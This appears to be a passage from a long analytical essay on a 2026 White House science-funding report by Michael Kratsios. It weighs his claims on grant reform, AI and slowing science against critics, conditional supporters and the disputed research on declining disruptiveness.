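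Kratsios argues that universities charge the government more for overhead than they charge other funders. He says institutions that on average collect an effective rate of more than 40% from NIH often accept 10 to 15% from private funders. At those rates, a foundation would pay $25,000 to $37,500 in overhead on $250,000 of direct costs, and NIH would pay over $100,000. The source for the private rates is the February 2025 NIH notice that announced the administration's 15% cap. Kratsios accepts that some overhead pays for facilities scientists use every day, but he thinks too much of it supports administrators.

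### China and control of public money

Kratsios says that twenty years ago China spent a negligible fraction of what the United States did on research and development, and that by some measures it now spends as much, after adjusting for its lower prices. The Soviet Union never came this close, because its economy was much smaller. In July 2026 he told the House science committee that the United States "no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US pushes AI science race against China*). He also points to countries that have changed how they fund science, including Britain, which set up a metascience unit in 2024.

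China's spending gives the United States a reason to want better research, but it doesn't show that review panels are holding American research back. Kratsios combines this factual point with a value judgment, that the benefits of American science should go "to the American people first", which is why he cares so much about manufacturing as well as discovery.

Kratsios's argument about accountability is mostly about values. He thinks that because taxpayers provide the money, the government they elect should decide what it is for, and scientists should then be free to design and carry out the research. He objects that scientists who receive grants also serve as the reviewers who award them, and he accuses parts of academia of using "autonomy" to avoid scrutiny. His division of labor between government and scientists leaves out the most contentious step, deciding who gets a particular grant.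 A reader could agree that elected governments should set priorities and still want scientists to pick the projects.

Kratsios also claims that agencies had stopped choosing projects purely on merit. He says the share of new NSF grants focused on diversity, equity and inclusion rose from a fraction of a percent in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2024. That figure comes from a report by Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, and depends heavily on which grants count as having that focus. Whether a funder should consider a project's effect on who takes part in science is a question of values.

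Kratsios put more emphasis on money and industry when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him for the *New York Times* in October 2026. Donovan, who disputes most of what Kratsios said, picks out four claims:

- American policy still rests on the linear model, from basic research at universities to companies' products.
- Science is slowing down, and the private sector should play a larger part in it.
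- AI is causing a revolution, and scientific institutions have to change if they want to stay relevant.
- The government spends so much on science that the public deserves more accountability and oversight.

None of these is directly about peer review. Kratsios complained that NIH money goes mainly to late-career researchers and crowds out younger people with bold ideas, which is similar to the report's argument about age. But if Donovan's summary is fair, Kratsios now presents the reform less as a way to fix how agencies choose projects than as a change in who does research and who oversees it.

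### Why AI is supposed to make this urgent

Kratsios expects AI to speed up research enormously. He also cites it as a reason to reform grants, arguing that AI makes proposals and papers easy to write while judging them remains slow. One leading AI conference received about 60% more submissions in 2025 than the year before. Researchers there had to review nonsensical AI-written papers and respond to poor AI-written reviews of their own work.

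Grant panels could face the same problem. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 applications, has three people read each one closely and funds 100. That takes 3,000 close readings, and the success rate is 10%. If AI doubles the number of applications and the budget stays the same, the agency needs 6,000 close readings and the success rate falls to 5%. Reviewers then have less time for each application while needing to make finer distinctions.

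Kratsios borrows part of this argument from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who warned in 2025 that AI could increase the number of papers published while slowing progress. He compares the danger to a century of American forest policy. Putting out every small fire looked like a success each time, but let dead wood build up until the fires became much worse. AI could similarly help every individual scientist and still harm science as a whole.

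He names three things that will limit research however capable AI becomes: the wait for experimental data, the time it takes to grow cells or build machines, and institutions. The government can change only the last of these by rewriting its rules. In *Tentative agreement on how science should be supported?*, Clancy (2026) also expects AI to force change. He adds that the current system was already losing credibility after the pandemic and the discovery that many published results could not be replicated.

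The prediction about volume is plausible, but it supports some of Kratsios's remedies better than others. Long grants would help, because a scientist with secure funding applies less often. Golden tickets would not reduce the reading, since a reviewer has to read a proposal before championing it. Fast grants could make the problem worse if a short application attracts many more applicants.

### Where the ideas came from

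Most of the report's ideas about funding come from a small group of economists, scientists and think tanks who have promoted them for years. Of the report's 186 notes, five cite IFP's own publications and two cite a 2025 chapter by Caleb Watney, an IFP co-founder, in a collection that IFP helped publish. Some of these seven notes support important claims. The report cites only an IFP essay by the economist Heidi Williams for its statement that reviewers of the same NIH proposal often contradict each other, though Kratsios could have cited the original experiments. His plan for AI systems that check published results also comes from an IFP proposal.

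Watney's chapter, a think-tank proposal, was called "Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding". About a year later, in 2026, NSF launched a $1.5 billion X-Labs program. *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026) calls the program the first of its kind in the federal government.

The same people appear repeatedly. Four notes cite work by Adam Marblestone. He has a stake in one of the models Kratsios recommends, because he runs Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up focused research organizations. Cowen, who interviewed Kratsios in October, co-founded Fast Grants, the private program the report uses as its model for quick awards. Cowen and Marblestone had earlier appeared together on an IFP podcast episode about ARPA agencies, focused research organizations and fast grants, and Williams had appeared on another about how to run experiments.

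This makes praise from this group weak evidence that the report has persuaded anyone new. The ideas may still be right, and the report also cites peer-reviewed economics, including several papers by Pierre Azoulay of MIT. Lauer's support for fundamental reform counts for more because he ran the system for a decade. But he has his own remedy, block grants, which would replace many small awards with larger sums that carry fewer conditions.

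Kratsios cites no sources in the section of the report that argues for political accountability. The case for golden tickets or fast grants does not depend on that argument.

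## Critics and conditional supporters

Some critics reject Kratsios's proposal outright. Others like many of his funding methods but doubt that agencies can test them fairly while losing money and staff. News coverage has sometimes conflated the two groups. Physics World, for example, counted the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy group, among the report's detractors because FAS objects to grant rules that OMB has proposed. But Jacob Robertson and Cate Young call the report "a timely, constructive contribution" in FAS's *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* (2026).

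Opponents of the proposal include Democrats on the House science committee, the American Association of University Professors, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the advocacy group Stand Up for Science. Several former officials also oppose it. Neal Lane directed NSF in the 1990s and advised President Bill Clinton on science, Jeremy Berg directed one of NIH's institutes, and Cole Donovan worked at OSTP before joining the Stand Up for Science Foundation. The Association of American Medical Colleges has been more careful. Pierce reports that scientists fear the changes could hurt research universities and academic medical centers, but does not state a position for the association.

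### The case for rejecting it

Donovan (2026), in *OSTP Vision for Science is a ‘Golden Age’ for Corporations*, set out the fullest version of this case three days after the report appeared. He thinks Kratsios copied the form of Vannevar Bush's report, even its font, to lend weight to policies the administration had already chosen. He compares Kratsios's report to the justification a private equity firm writes before it carves up a company, in this case the American university system, in the name of efficiency. Donovan advises policy experts to spend little time on the report and to watch the new rules and the cancelled grants instead.

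Democrats made much the same complaint at the July hearing, saying the report masks damage to American science, according to *Trump officials herald a 'golden age' of science* (Riddle, 2026). Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said that big promises mean nothing when agencies cancel grants midway and delay awards for months. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, quotes her and lists omissions from Kratsios's report, including the cuts proposed for 2027 and NSF's lack of a director.

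Tess DeBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told Physics World that no amount of experimentation could make up for cuts as large as the administration wants. The administration proposed to cut NSF's budget by 53%, so NSF would have to get 2.1 times as much science from each remaining dollar (1 ÷ 0.47) to keep the total the same. Nobody has claimed that golden tickets or fast grants could double the value of a research budget.

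On money, Kratsios replies that past increases in spending did not bring more discovery. Even if he is right, halving a budget could still do substantial harm, because a funder making deep cuts may drop good projects along with mediocre ones.

The charge of distraction is harder to assess because it concerns motive. Kratsios may well believe in the report's ideas, since many of them are older than this administration and he was arguing for new funding methods in May 2025, but the report could still draw attention away from cuts. Donovan goes too far, though, when he says the report's only power is to shape the conversation. It came with a memorandum that orders the largest agencies to write action plans, and a university that followed his advice could miss the resulting changes.

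Donovan also accuses the administration of moving public money toward AI companies and the firms that run the largest data centers. His main evidence is the Genesis Mission, which he says the Energy Department is paying for with money redirected from existing science, including money meant for the next generation of research facilities. Scientists have told him they now have to justify every project in terms of Genesis to get it funded.

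Berg told the *New York Times* that he thinks the administration is trying to turn research funding into "a venture capital model". Investors need a product that a company can own and sell, and basic research often doesn't produce one for decades. Donovan gives the example of research on how cells reproduce, which eventually led to bacteria that make human insulin. A company would have had little reason to pay for the early work, because it couldn't have foreseen the product or kept competitors from using the findings. Donovan adds that charities and businesses are very unlikely to be able to fill the gap, based on figures from the Science Philanthropy Alliance, which promotes private giving to research.

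The same worry applies to large projects with purely scientific aims. Kratsios recommends a "moonshot infrastructure" to map the connections in mammalian brains. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*, researchers in the field warn that it could take money from basic research, which has already suffered cuts.

Kratsios and Vought partly answer this criticism in their memorandum, which directs agencies to support AI research that industry is unlikely to fund and to give foundational research a larger share of their budgets. But Kratsios also told the House committee that he wanted more money to go to private companies. Donovan gives no figure for how much Genesis money companies have received, so his evidence that the money comes out of other science is stronger than his evidence about who receives it.

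A third objection is that money for individual scientists cannot replace what universities provide. April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, made this point at the hearing, according to *美呼吁对“僵化”的科学体系进行重大改革* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's coverage. A doctoral student with a portable fellowship can take her stipend to another university, but not the electron microscope, the technician who maintains it or the adviser who taught her to use it. Universities pay for such things partly out of indirect costs, which Kratsios wants to limit. If he got both changes, universities would have less money to equip their laboratories, even though they would have more reason to compete for fellows.

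Graduate school places are already getting harder to find. Donovan cites Association of American Universities figures in which domestic applicants to doctoral programs rose 3% from 2025 to 2026, while domestic admissions fell 13%. An American applicant's chance of getting in therefore fell by about 16% (0.87 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 0.84). Admissions of foreign students fell by 17%. Donovan blames the administration. The figures alone don't prove this, but a department that cannot count on its grants has an obvious reason to admit fewer students.

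Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Eos that funding scientists outside universities would put more research beyond universities' systems of accountability. Universities investigate accusations of fraud, run the ethics boards that approve experiments on people, and account for how scientists spend their grants. A new nonprofit laboratory would have to build these systems or pay someone else to run them.

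Kratsios replies in the report that universities "remain essential for training scientists and pursuing fundamental questions", and presents research outside them as an addition. The objection is also weaker against fellowships than it first appears, because universities would still receive ordinary research grants. It has more force against the new independent research organizations, which McClain Delaney fears will win money through their relationship with the administration rather than the quality of their science.

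She also complained that Kratsios was changing too much too quickly, before consulting the people affected. He did consult some of them through OSTP's public request for ideas on accelerating science, to which FAS sent a list. Vannevar Bush published his advisory committees' reports as appendices, so readers could see who had recommended what, but Donovan points out that Kratsios published nothing similar.

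Nearly all these critics object to political control. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts 576 "attacks on science" by the administration in a year and a half, including firings, funding cuts and censorship. The professors' association says reforms must strengthen scientific independence. Donovan mocks Kratsios for praising "permissionless innovation" while the administration builds a system that requires scientists to get a political appointee's permission to receive a grant.

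Lane told Physics World that the administration can't credibly claim to support "gold standard science" without peer review. Kratsios and Vought's memorandum does not propose ending peer review, since it keeps review panels and adds other methods, but a narrower version of Lane's concern still applies. Panels of outside scientists limit how much an official's preferences can determine an award. Several of the alternatives, especially stronger program officers, would give more of the choice to people whom the administration can hire and fire. Program officers might use that discretion well if they are independent, but an agency under political pressure might use it to reward its friends.

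Kratsios replies that elected officials should set only the goals, and he denies that OSTP reviews individual NSF grants.

Donovan's complaint that the ideas are old is less persuasive. He notes that the first ARPA dates from 1958, and says X-Labs differ from the national laboratories mainly in being newer. This is a fair response to the White House's claim that the report is the first comprehensive rethinking of American science in 80 years, but a poor argument against the methods, since a method with a long record is easier to judge.

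### Support with conditions

Leading scientists had made some of Kratsios's recommendations before he did. In June 2026 Marcia McNutt, then finishing her term as president of the National Academy of Sciences, urged researchers to learn what industry needs and to use AI to work more efficiently. According to Eos, the report largely matches her advice.

The conditional supporters go further and welcome much of the program for changing how agencies award grants. Besides FAS, they include researchers at the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), an international partnership of research funders and academics, and Zachary Pirtle, an engineer and former civil servant now at Arizona State University. Mark Skinner of SSTI, an organization that promotes technology-based economic development in the states, likes the plans for faster awards and regional innovation hubs but expects his readers to want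 more detail before they welcome other parts.

Robertson and Young at FAS say the outcome depends on what agencies can carry out. They want an interagency committee to approve experiments in grantmaking, and a fellowship that brings outside experts into government for fixed terms. They also suggest making one agency a testbed, where officials could try new ways of awarding grants without putting an essential program at risk. If fast grants attracted thousands of hopeless applications there, NIH could learn from that agency's experience.

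An experiment also needs a stable budget. NIH might run the golden-ticket trial that Kratsios proposes and, after five years, compare grants from 20 study sections that had the tickets with grants from 20 that did not. If it made half as many grants as planned, the margin of error would grow by about 40%, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of grants. Cancellations could do worse damage by biasing the comparison. If officials ended grants on controversial subjects, and golden tickets had funded more of those, the tickets would look worse than they were.

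Such disruption has already begun. Congress rejected the administration's deepest proposed cuts to NIH and NSF, but the agencies did not recover the staff they had lost, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Algae as Analogy in an Age of Disruption and Transition Complexity*. By April 2026, NSF had awarded only about a fifth of its typical number of grants for the fiscal year, and NIH about half.

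Pirtle (2026), in *A better mythology for science?*, explains why the loss of staff matters. He distinguishes the "high church" of science policy, which issues presidential orders and OSTP reports, from the "low church" of thousands of officials who run programs. Mid-career program officers do much to steer research, and many ignore pronouncements from above. Kratsios therefore needs their cooperation, and they need time to work out how to apply his ideas.

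Pirtle admires the report's attention to "tacit knowledge", the skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Kratsios has technicians and craftspeople in mind, but Pirtle points out that government teams have it too, and that managers often underestimate how much is lost when a team breaks up. For instance, an experienced program officer may know which laboratories routinely promise more than they deliver, and her successor won't find that in any file. The eminent outsiders whom Kratsios and Vought want as program officers would bring new expertise but would still need someone to teach them how the agency works.

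Pirtle also doubts that officials will adopt the report's philosophy if their budget instructions contradict it. Kratsios rejects the linear model, yet he and Vought tell agencies to favor early-stage research because it underpins later technology. Pirtle expects those instructions to influence what program officers do more than the report will.

The third condition is that agencies publish what they learn, including results that embarrass them. A warning comes from the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, which required agencies to list the questions they needed answered and appoint officers to evaluate their programs. In the Federation of American Scientists' *What the Metascience Community Should Learn From the Federal Evidence Movement*, a former leader of OMB's evidence team, which no longer exists, describes what went wrong. Evaluations often ended after the budget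 decisions they were meant to inform. Evaluation officers frequently had to do two or three jobs, often with no dedicated staff or protected budget. Some political leaders didn't want to know whether their ideas had failed.

The same essay distinguishes three kinds of research unit. If NIH's trial found no benefit from golden tickets, the weakest kind would only publish the result. Under the middle kind, the officials who run the grants would have to consider the finding before their next decision. Under the strongest, NIH would have agreed in advance to drop the tickets if they failed to reach a set standard. The 2018 law aimed for the middle kind and often produced the weakest. Kratsios shares the concern that findings will be ignored, but he and Vought left the powers he wants for metascience units out of the memorandum.

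FAS thinks OMB's proposed grant rules would undermine the same goals. One rule would bar scientists from using grant money for journal publication fees unless Congress or the agency had approved it beforehand. Those fees often pay to make an article free to read, so the rule would work against the openness that the administration's science standards require. FAS wants OMB to weigh the costs and benefits of such changes before imposing them.

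Some people who study science oppose a government metascience unit. Berna Devezer, a professor at the University of Idaho, calls the idea "fundamentally misguided" (Curry, 2026, *Meta Morsels 4*). She argues that fields differ too much for one office to find rules that suit them all, and that nobody can measure scientific progress reliably over a few years. An office that needs results soon will measure whatever is easy to count, and agencies will then fund more of it. Katalin Karikó's early work on messenger RNA would have looked like a failure by most measures available in the 1990s.

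NSF opened an Office of Metascience in September 2026. Its director, Jason Gallo, told a RoRI meeting in November that outsiders would evaluate the design and results of the office's experiments, and that it would publish all its findings, including negative ones. The office plans to start assembling research teams at different institutions in early 2027. Gallo's promises address the fear that officials will hide bad results, but they do less to address Devezer's objection, which would apply even to an honest office if it measured the wrong things. Jen Gold, co-founder of the British unit, recommends keeping such offices small and funding outside researchers, which would at least bring in other views about what to measure.

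### The charge that metascience is being co-opted

Some metascience researchers worry that the administration is using their field's findings to discredit the science they wanted to improve. *Weaponized metascience* (2025) makes an early version of this charge in response to Senator Ted Cruz's report on NSF grants. The writer's research group also searches large collections of text for patterns, but the writer objects to the report's purpose, which was to undermine the standing of scientific research. Kratsios took his figure for diversity-focused NSF grants from Cruz's report 18 months after the writer had condemned the report as political.

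The charge spread after Trump's order on "gold standard science" in May 2025, which drew on scientists' own complaints about results that others can't reproduce. In *Weaponization of Reproducibility and Open Science*, a collection of articles from the University of Zurich, an anonymous government scientist says the White House was using this language to justify its proposed cuts. Kratsios told reporters that the order was meant to rebuild public confidence, according to the Star Tribune's *Why Trump’s push for ‘gold-standard science’ has researchers alarmed*.

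Researchers at the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) are more hopeful, but their study of 18 countries, *Seize the Meta-Moment* (2026), warns that political support could tie metascience to a narrow agenda of speed, efficiency and disruption. A trial can show that fast grants reach scientists sooner, but not whether the country should spend more on cancer or on quantum computing. Officials who claim only to be following the data may be hiding a choice of that kind. In *Eighteen ways of looking at metascience*, Wilsdon and two colleagues (2026) accept that the field's founders may not be able to control how the US government uses their vocabulary. They think the founders should discuss the politics openly instead of pretending to be neutral.

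In *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold* (Curry, 2026), Stephen Curry, also of RoRI, tries to say how much political direction is acceptable. He finds reasonable ideas in Kratsios's report alongside a caricature of universities as bureaucratic and out of touch. He thinks it "a bit rich" for an administration that cut research on topics it disliked to accuse universities of political meddling, but he also wants academics to make a better case for their independence. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries adopted the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, a one-page statement that draws on Kratsios's report and makes no specific commitments. Germany's association of university heads responded that scientific rather than political principles should come first in funding. Curry calls this response "tin-eared" and a poor way to start a constructive dialogue. He prefers the approach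 of Sarah de Rijcke, head of Leiden University, who links academic freedom to a duty to produce reliable knowledge and wants protection for questions whose value nobody can show in advance.

The strongest evidence of co-option is that the administration praises experiments with research funding while proposing to cut the budgets that would pay for them. The findings, such as evidence that reviewers disagree with one another, are equally sound whether a reformer or a budget cutter cites them. A slowdown in science, if there is one, doesn't by itself justify spending less, because a government could just as reasonably spend more if discoveries have become harder to make.

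### Six disagreements

Kratsios and his critics agree about some of the problems. A critic quoted in Payload, a space news outlet, called the report's complaints about paperwork and uncertain funding legitimate, but refused to consider them apart from what the administration is doing to science. The two sides disagree on six questions. Evidence could largely settle the first four, but the last two also depend on how much power elected officials should have over research and how much the public should pay for it.

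| Question | Kratsios | Those who reject the proposal | Those who support it on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has science slowed? | Yes, and the way agencies fund it is partly to blame. | Donovan considers the evidence relatively weak and easy to misuse. | RoRI's researchers care about the direction of science as well as its speed. |
| Do review panels choose badly? | They recognize good work but miss the exceptional. | Lane regards expert review as the gold standard. | Faherty thinks funders have run too few experiments to judge most reforms. |
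| Do the alternatives choose better? | Agencies should use several methods and compare them. | McClain Delaney fears that new organizations will win money through connections. | Agencies should test the methods, with outside evaluation and full publication. |
| What will AI add? | It will speed up research enormously, so agencies should make it central. | It helps with some tasks, but Genesis takes money from other science. | FAS says the benefits depend on good data, trained people and careful testing. |
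| Who should control grants? | Elected officials should set goals, and scientists should do the research. | Political appointees will end up choosing projects. | Curry accepts political direction, within limits that protect independent inquiry. |
| How much does money matter? | Past increases did not buy more discovery. | The proposed cuts would outweigh any gain from reform. | Experiments need stable budgets and experienced staff. |

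## Has science slowed, and is the funding system the cause?

Economists who say that science is slowing mean that each researcher, or each dollar, now produces less progress, even though scientists publish more papers than ever and companies spend more on research. *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) gives the broadest figures. American output per person grew by about 2.5% a year from 1948 to 1973, 2% from 1974 to 1999 and 1.4% since 2000, although the number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s. The postwar data contradict Paul Romer's Nobel-winning model, in which growth rises in proportion to the number of researchers.

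Kratsios claims that progress per dollar has fallen and that an "increasingly calcified system" has driven up the cost. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong, but the evidence for the second is thin, and much of it comes from industries that don't use grant panels.

### Chips, crops and drugs

Many things besides science affect economic growth, so studies of particular technologies are a better test. The best known, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), divided each technology's rate of improvement by the amount of research behind it. It measured the amount of research as spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, which gives a rough number of researchers.

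Computer chips are a clear example. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributes about one eighteenth as much, a fall of roughly 7% a year, which halves productivity about every decade.

Kratsios also cites the study's results for farming and medicine. Crop research has grown by a factor of 3 to 25 since 1969, depending on the measure, while yield growth has stayed about the same. The years of life saved per clinical trial peaked in the mid-1980s and then fell sharply. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews the study alongside other evidence and also finds research effort rising across very different fields.

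These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts as much as going from 2 billion to 4 billion, because both are one doubling. Someone who counted the transistors added would conclude that researchers had become vastly more productive. Percentages are the right choice for explaining economic growth, which economists also measure in percentages, but they set a demanding standard.

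For drugs, Kratsios relies on a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues. It found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, had fallen about eighty-fold since 1950, halving roughly every nine years. Scannell's group called this "Eroom's law", spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

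Kratsios goes further and writes that drug approvals "have flatlined" despite large funding increases since the 1990s. This is wrong for the years since 2012. The Food and Drug Administration approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024. Spending also rose, so the count alone can't show whether drugs became cheaper to develop. But *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 follow-up that Scannell co-wrote, found that the long fall in drugs per dollar had stopped around 2010.

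### The disruption index

Kratsios twice cites *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) as evidence that papers and patents have become less original. The study uses a "disruption index", also called the CD index, which assumes that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later scientists will cite that paper without citing the work it built on.

To calculate the index for one paper, a researcher sorts the papers that came out in the following five years into three groups:

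- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The formula is:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A score of 1 means that the paper completely replaced its references in later citations, and −1 means that every later paper that cited it also cited them. Suppose 10 later papers cite only the paper, 4 cite it together with its references, and 6 cite only the references. The score is (10 − 4) / 20 = 0.3.

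Park and colleagues applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average score for social science papers fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010. In the physical sciences it fell from 0.36 to zero.

These averages can fall without any drop in the number of breakthroughs. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 41 million papers in which the share with a score above zero dropped from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same, as Park's team had also found. Kratsios's claim that "the rate of significant breakthroughs appears to have slowed" is therefore right per paper but not per year. Even so, a much larger and more expensive research enterprise that produced the same number of breakthroughs would be less productive.

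### The dispute over missing references

The index has a weakness when a paper's reference list is empty. B and R are then both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 if at least one later paper cites it. In the example above, if a database lost the new paper's references, all 14 papers that cite it would count toward F, and its score would rise from 0.3 to 14/14 = 1.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) argued that such errors produced the decline. The original study's averages included 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1, but a bug in the plotting software left them out of its charts of how scores were distributed. Holst's team randomly sampled 100 papers and 100 patents that scored 1 and had no recorded references. When they opened the documents, they found references in 93 of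 the papers and 98 of the patents. After they removed everything that scored 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

Records of older papers are more likely to be missing references. Suppose every paper truly scores 0.05, but the database lacks the references for 30% of papers from 1945 and 5% of papers from 2010. The average score would fall from about 0.34 to 0.10 with no change in the science.

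Holst and colleagues also shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number each paper made and received. The average score still fell over time, almost exactly as in the real data. A paper with no recorded references still has none after the shuffle, so the false perfect scores remain.

*Nature* published a later version of this critique on 12 August 2026, three weeks after Kratsios released his report. Its title is milder than the preprint's and says that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, said in a statement from Vrije Universiteit Brussel that "almost the entire decline" disappears once the errors are corrected. He added that this makes the 2023 study an unreliable guide but doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. His team had submitted the critique in 2023, and the preprint had been public for more than two years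 when Kratsios cited the 2023 study without mentioning the dispute.

The original authors replied in *Nature* the same day. In an earlier version of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) left out every paper without references and used the critics' database. Average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, compared with a 13.6-point rise in women's participation in research teams on the same scale. They also ran the critics' statistical model on their original data and found a decline of 0.082 for papers, close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and one that won a Nobel Prize (0.131).

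They also found problems in the critics' data. About a fifth of the sample they could check was not research, including obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Of the 100 papers Holst's team had inspected by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, the commercial database behind the 2023 study. Web of Science had recorded the references correctly for 45 of those 48. This greatly weakens the hand check as evidence about the original study, but it doesn't explain away the 972,161 papers with perfect scores, because those came from Web of Science.

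Both sides can be mostly right. A decline of 0.082 is statistically solid, but only about a fifth of the falls of 0.36 and 0.48 in the averages that made the study famous. The comparison is rough, since the statistical model also adjusts for other changes in how scientists cite, but it suggests that a smaller decline remains after most of the dramatic one has gone. Russell Funk, who co-wrote the original study, was too confident when he told INSEAD, Park's business school, that the interesting question is no longer whether disruptiveness is declining but why. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* judged the question still open.

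Other critics doubt the index even when the data are clean. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, note that scientists now have far more papers to cite. In the earlier example, suppose 5 of the 10 papers that cited only the new paper had also cited one of its references as a courtesy. F would fall to 5 and B would rise to 9, lowering the score from 0.3 to (5 − 9) / 20 = −0.2, though nobody's opinion of the paper had changed. The Economist reports that, after adjusting for this, Petersen's team found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Wu and colleagues object that the team's data start in 1995, after the steepest part of the decline.

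In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) sensibly test whether an index can find papers that other evidence has identified as highly disruptive, and whether it does so better than a citation count. They report that several widely studied indices have substantial limitations. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the disruption index outright as a measure of innovation. They were responding to a paper in *Science* that used falling disruption scores among older academics to discuss mandatory retirement, so Kratsios is not alone in applying the index to policy.

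However, most studies of trends in disruption report a decline. Wu and colleagues, a team that includes all three people who wrote the 2023 paper, list 105 such studies, and the large majority find a fall. Counting studies overstates the evidence, because many of them apply the same index to overlapping databases and would share its faults. Studies that don't use citations are more persuasive. One study of the wording of US patents found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Exceptions to the decline include artificial intelligence research after 2014 and fetal surgery. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) found that the number of highly disruptive patents has increased since 1980, especially in information technology.

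### Harder ideas or worse institutions

Even a proven slowdown would not show that review panels caused it. Companies design chips and develop most drugs, and their own managers choose the projects. The eighteen-fold rise in chip researchers is therefore not by itself evidence against panels. Scannell's group mainly blamed conditions in the drug industry, such as stricter regulators and the need for each new drug to beat good ones already on sale.

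Panels could still harm drug development indirectly. Drug companies build on biology that NIH pays for, so if panels kept rejecting the best biology, the companies would have fewer good leads. This hypothesis is reasonable, but Kratsios cites no evidence that the biology reaching companies has got worse or that panels are the reason. The timing also weakens his case, because drugs per dollar began falling around 1950, while his figures for the growth of paperwork start in 1991 and those for the aging of NIH grantees start in 1980.

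Similar declines appear where American grant panels have no influence. Nintil, a blog that examines the Bloom study critically, notes that Boeing and Hünermund applied the study's methods to China and Germany in 2020 and found falling research productivity in both. Wu and colleagues' list of fields with declining disruption includes cars, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. Either creative fields tend to become less disruptive as they mature, or the measures tend to fall for technical reasons, and neither explanation involves grant panels.

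Many economists think discoveries get harder to make over time. Ritter describes two versions of this view. Scientists may have picked the "low-hanging fruit", or the growing "burden of knowledge" may mean that each generation spends longer learning what is known and has less time to add to it. He notes that longer training can't be the full explanation, because the number of working researchers has grown a great deal even after adjusting for the extra training time.

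Kratsios accepts that a slowdown may be inevitable in some mature fields, but he thinks people have often been wrong to declare science nearly finished. One of Max Planck's professors told him that physics was almost complete, and Planck later helped found quantum mechanics. This is a good reason not to give up on a field, but it doesn't show that the next discovery will be cheap or that bad institutions made the last few expensive.

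City Journal's *How to Accelerate Science* blames institutions more directly, citing an ever-expanding bureaucracy and a system that rewards orthodoxy. Those problems could be slowing science even if new ideas are also getting harder to find. A scientist who needs ten years to master her field and then spends nine hours a week on paperwork loses time to both. The studies of chips, drugs and citations cannot separate the two effects, because they measure how much progress slowed, not what would have happened under another funding system. Wu and colleagues list more than ten proposed causes of falling disruption, including larger teams, remote collaboration and peer review, and report that no single cause has emerged as definitive.

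### What happens when a star scientist dies

The closest thing to causal evidence about incumbents is a 2019 paper by the MIT economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues. They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with the fields of similar scientists who lived. Nobody chooses which fields lose a leading scientist early, so the deaths work somewhat like an experiment. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

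This supports Kratsios's claim that established scientists can hold a field back, but it is weaker evidence about review panels. Very few of the stars were sitting on an NIH panel or editing a journal when they died, so they could not have blocked many outsiders by voting against them. Outsiders seem mostly to have been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. But they entered less often where the star's surviving collaborators had influence over grants or journals, which suggests that gatekeeping matters in some fields. Azoulay's team also studied only the life sciences, and only the effects of a star's death, which grant reform cannot reproduce.

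Johan Chu and James Evans suggest a different obstacle in a 2021 paper that Kratsios also cites. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers and found that central ideas change least in the largest fields. When a field publishes thousands of papers a year, readers can't weigh them all, so they fall back on well-known classics. New papers rarely displace those classics, and even successful ones tend to gain citations in a burst rather than gradually. If Chu and Evans are right, replacing review panels would do little unless it also reduced the pressure to publish.

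### Business research and the return on public money

Donovan doubts that science has slowed, but in his November 2026 reply to Kratsios he accepts the claim for the sake of argument and asks who was paying for research at the time. The private sector now funds about three-quarters of American research and development. Business spending has risen almost every year since the early 1980s, and companies pay for a third of basic research, up from 19% in 2000. If science slowed during those years, it slowed while business was taking the larger role that Kratsios recommends.

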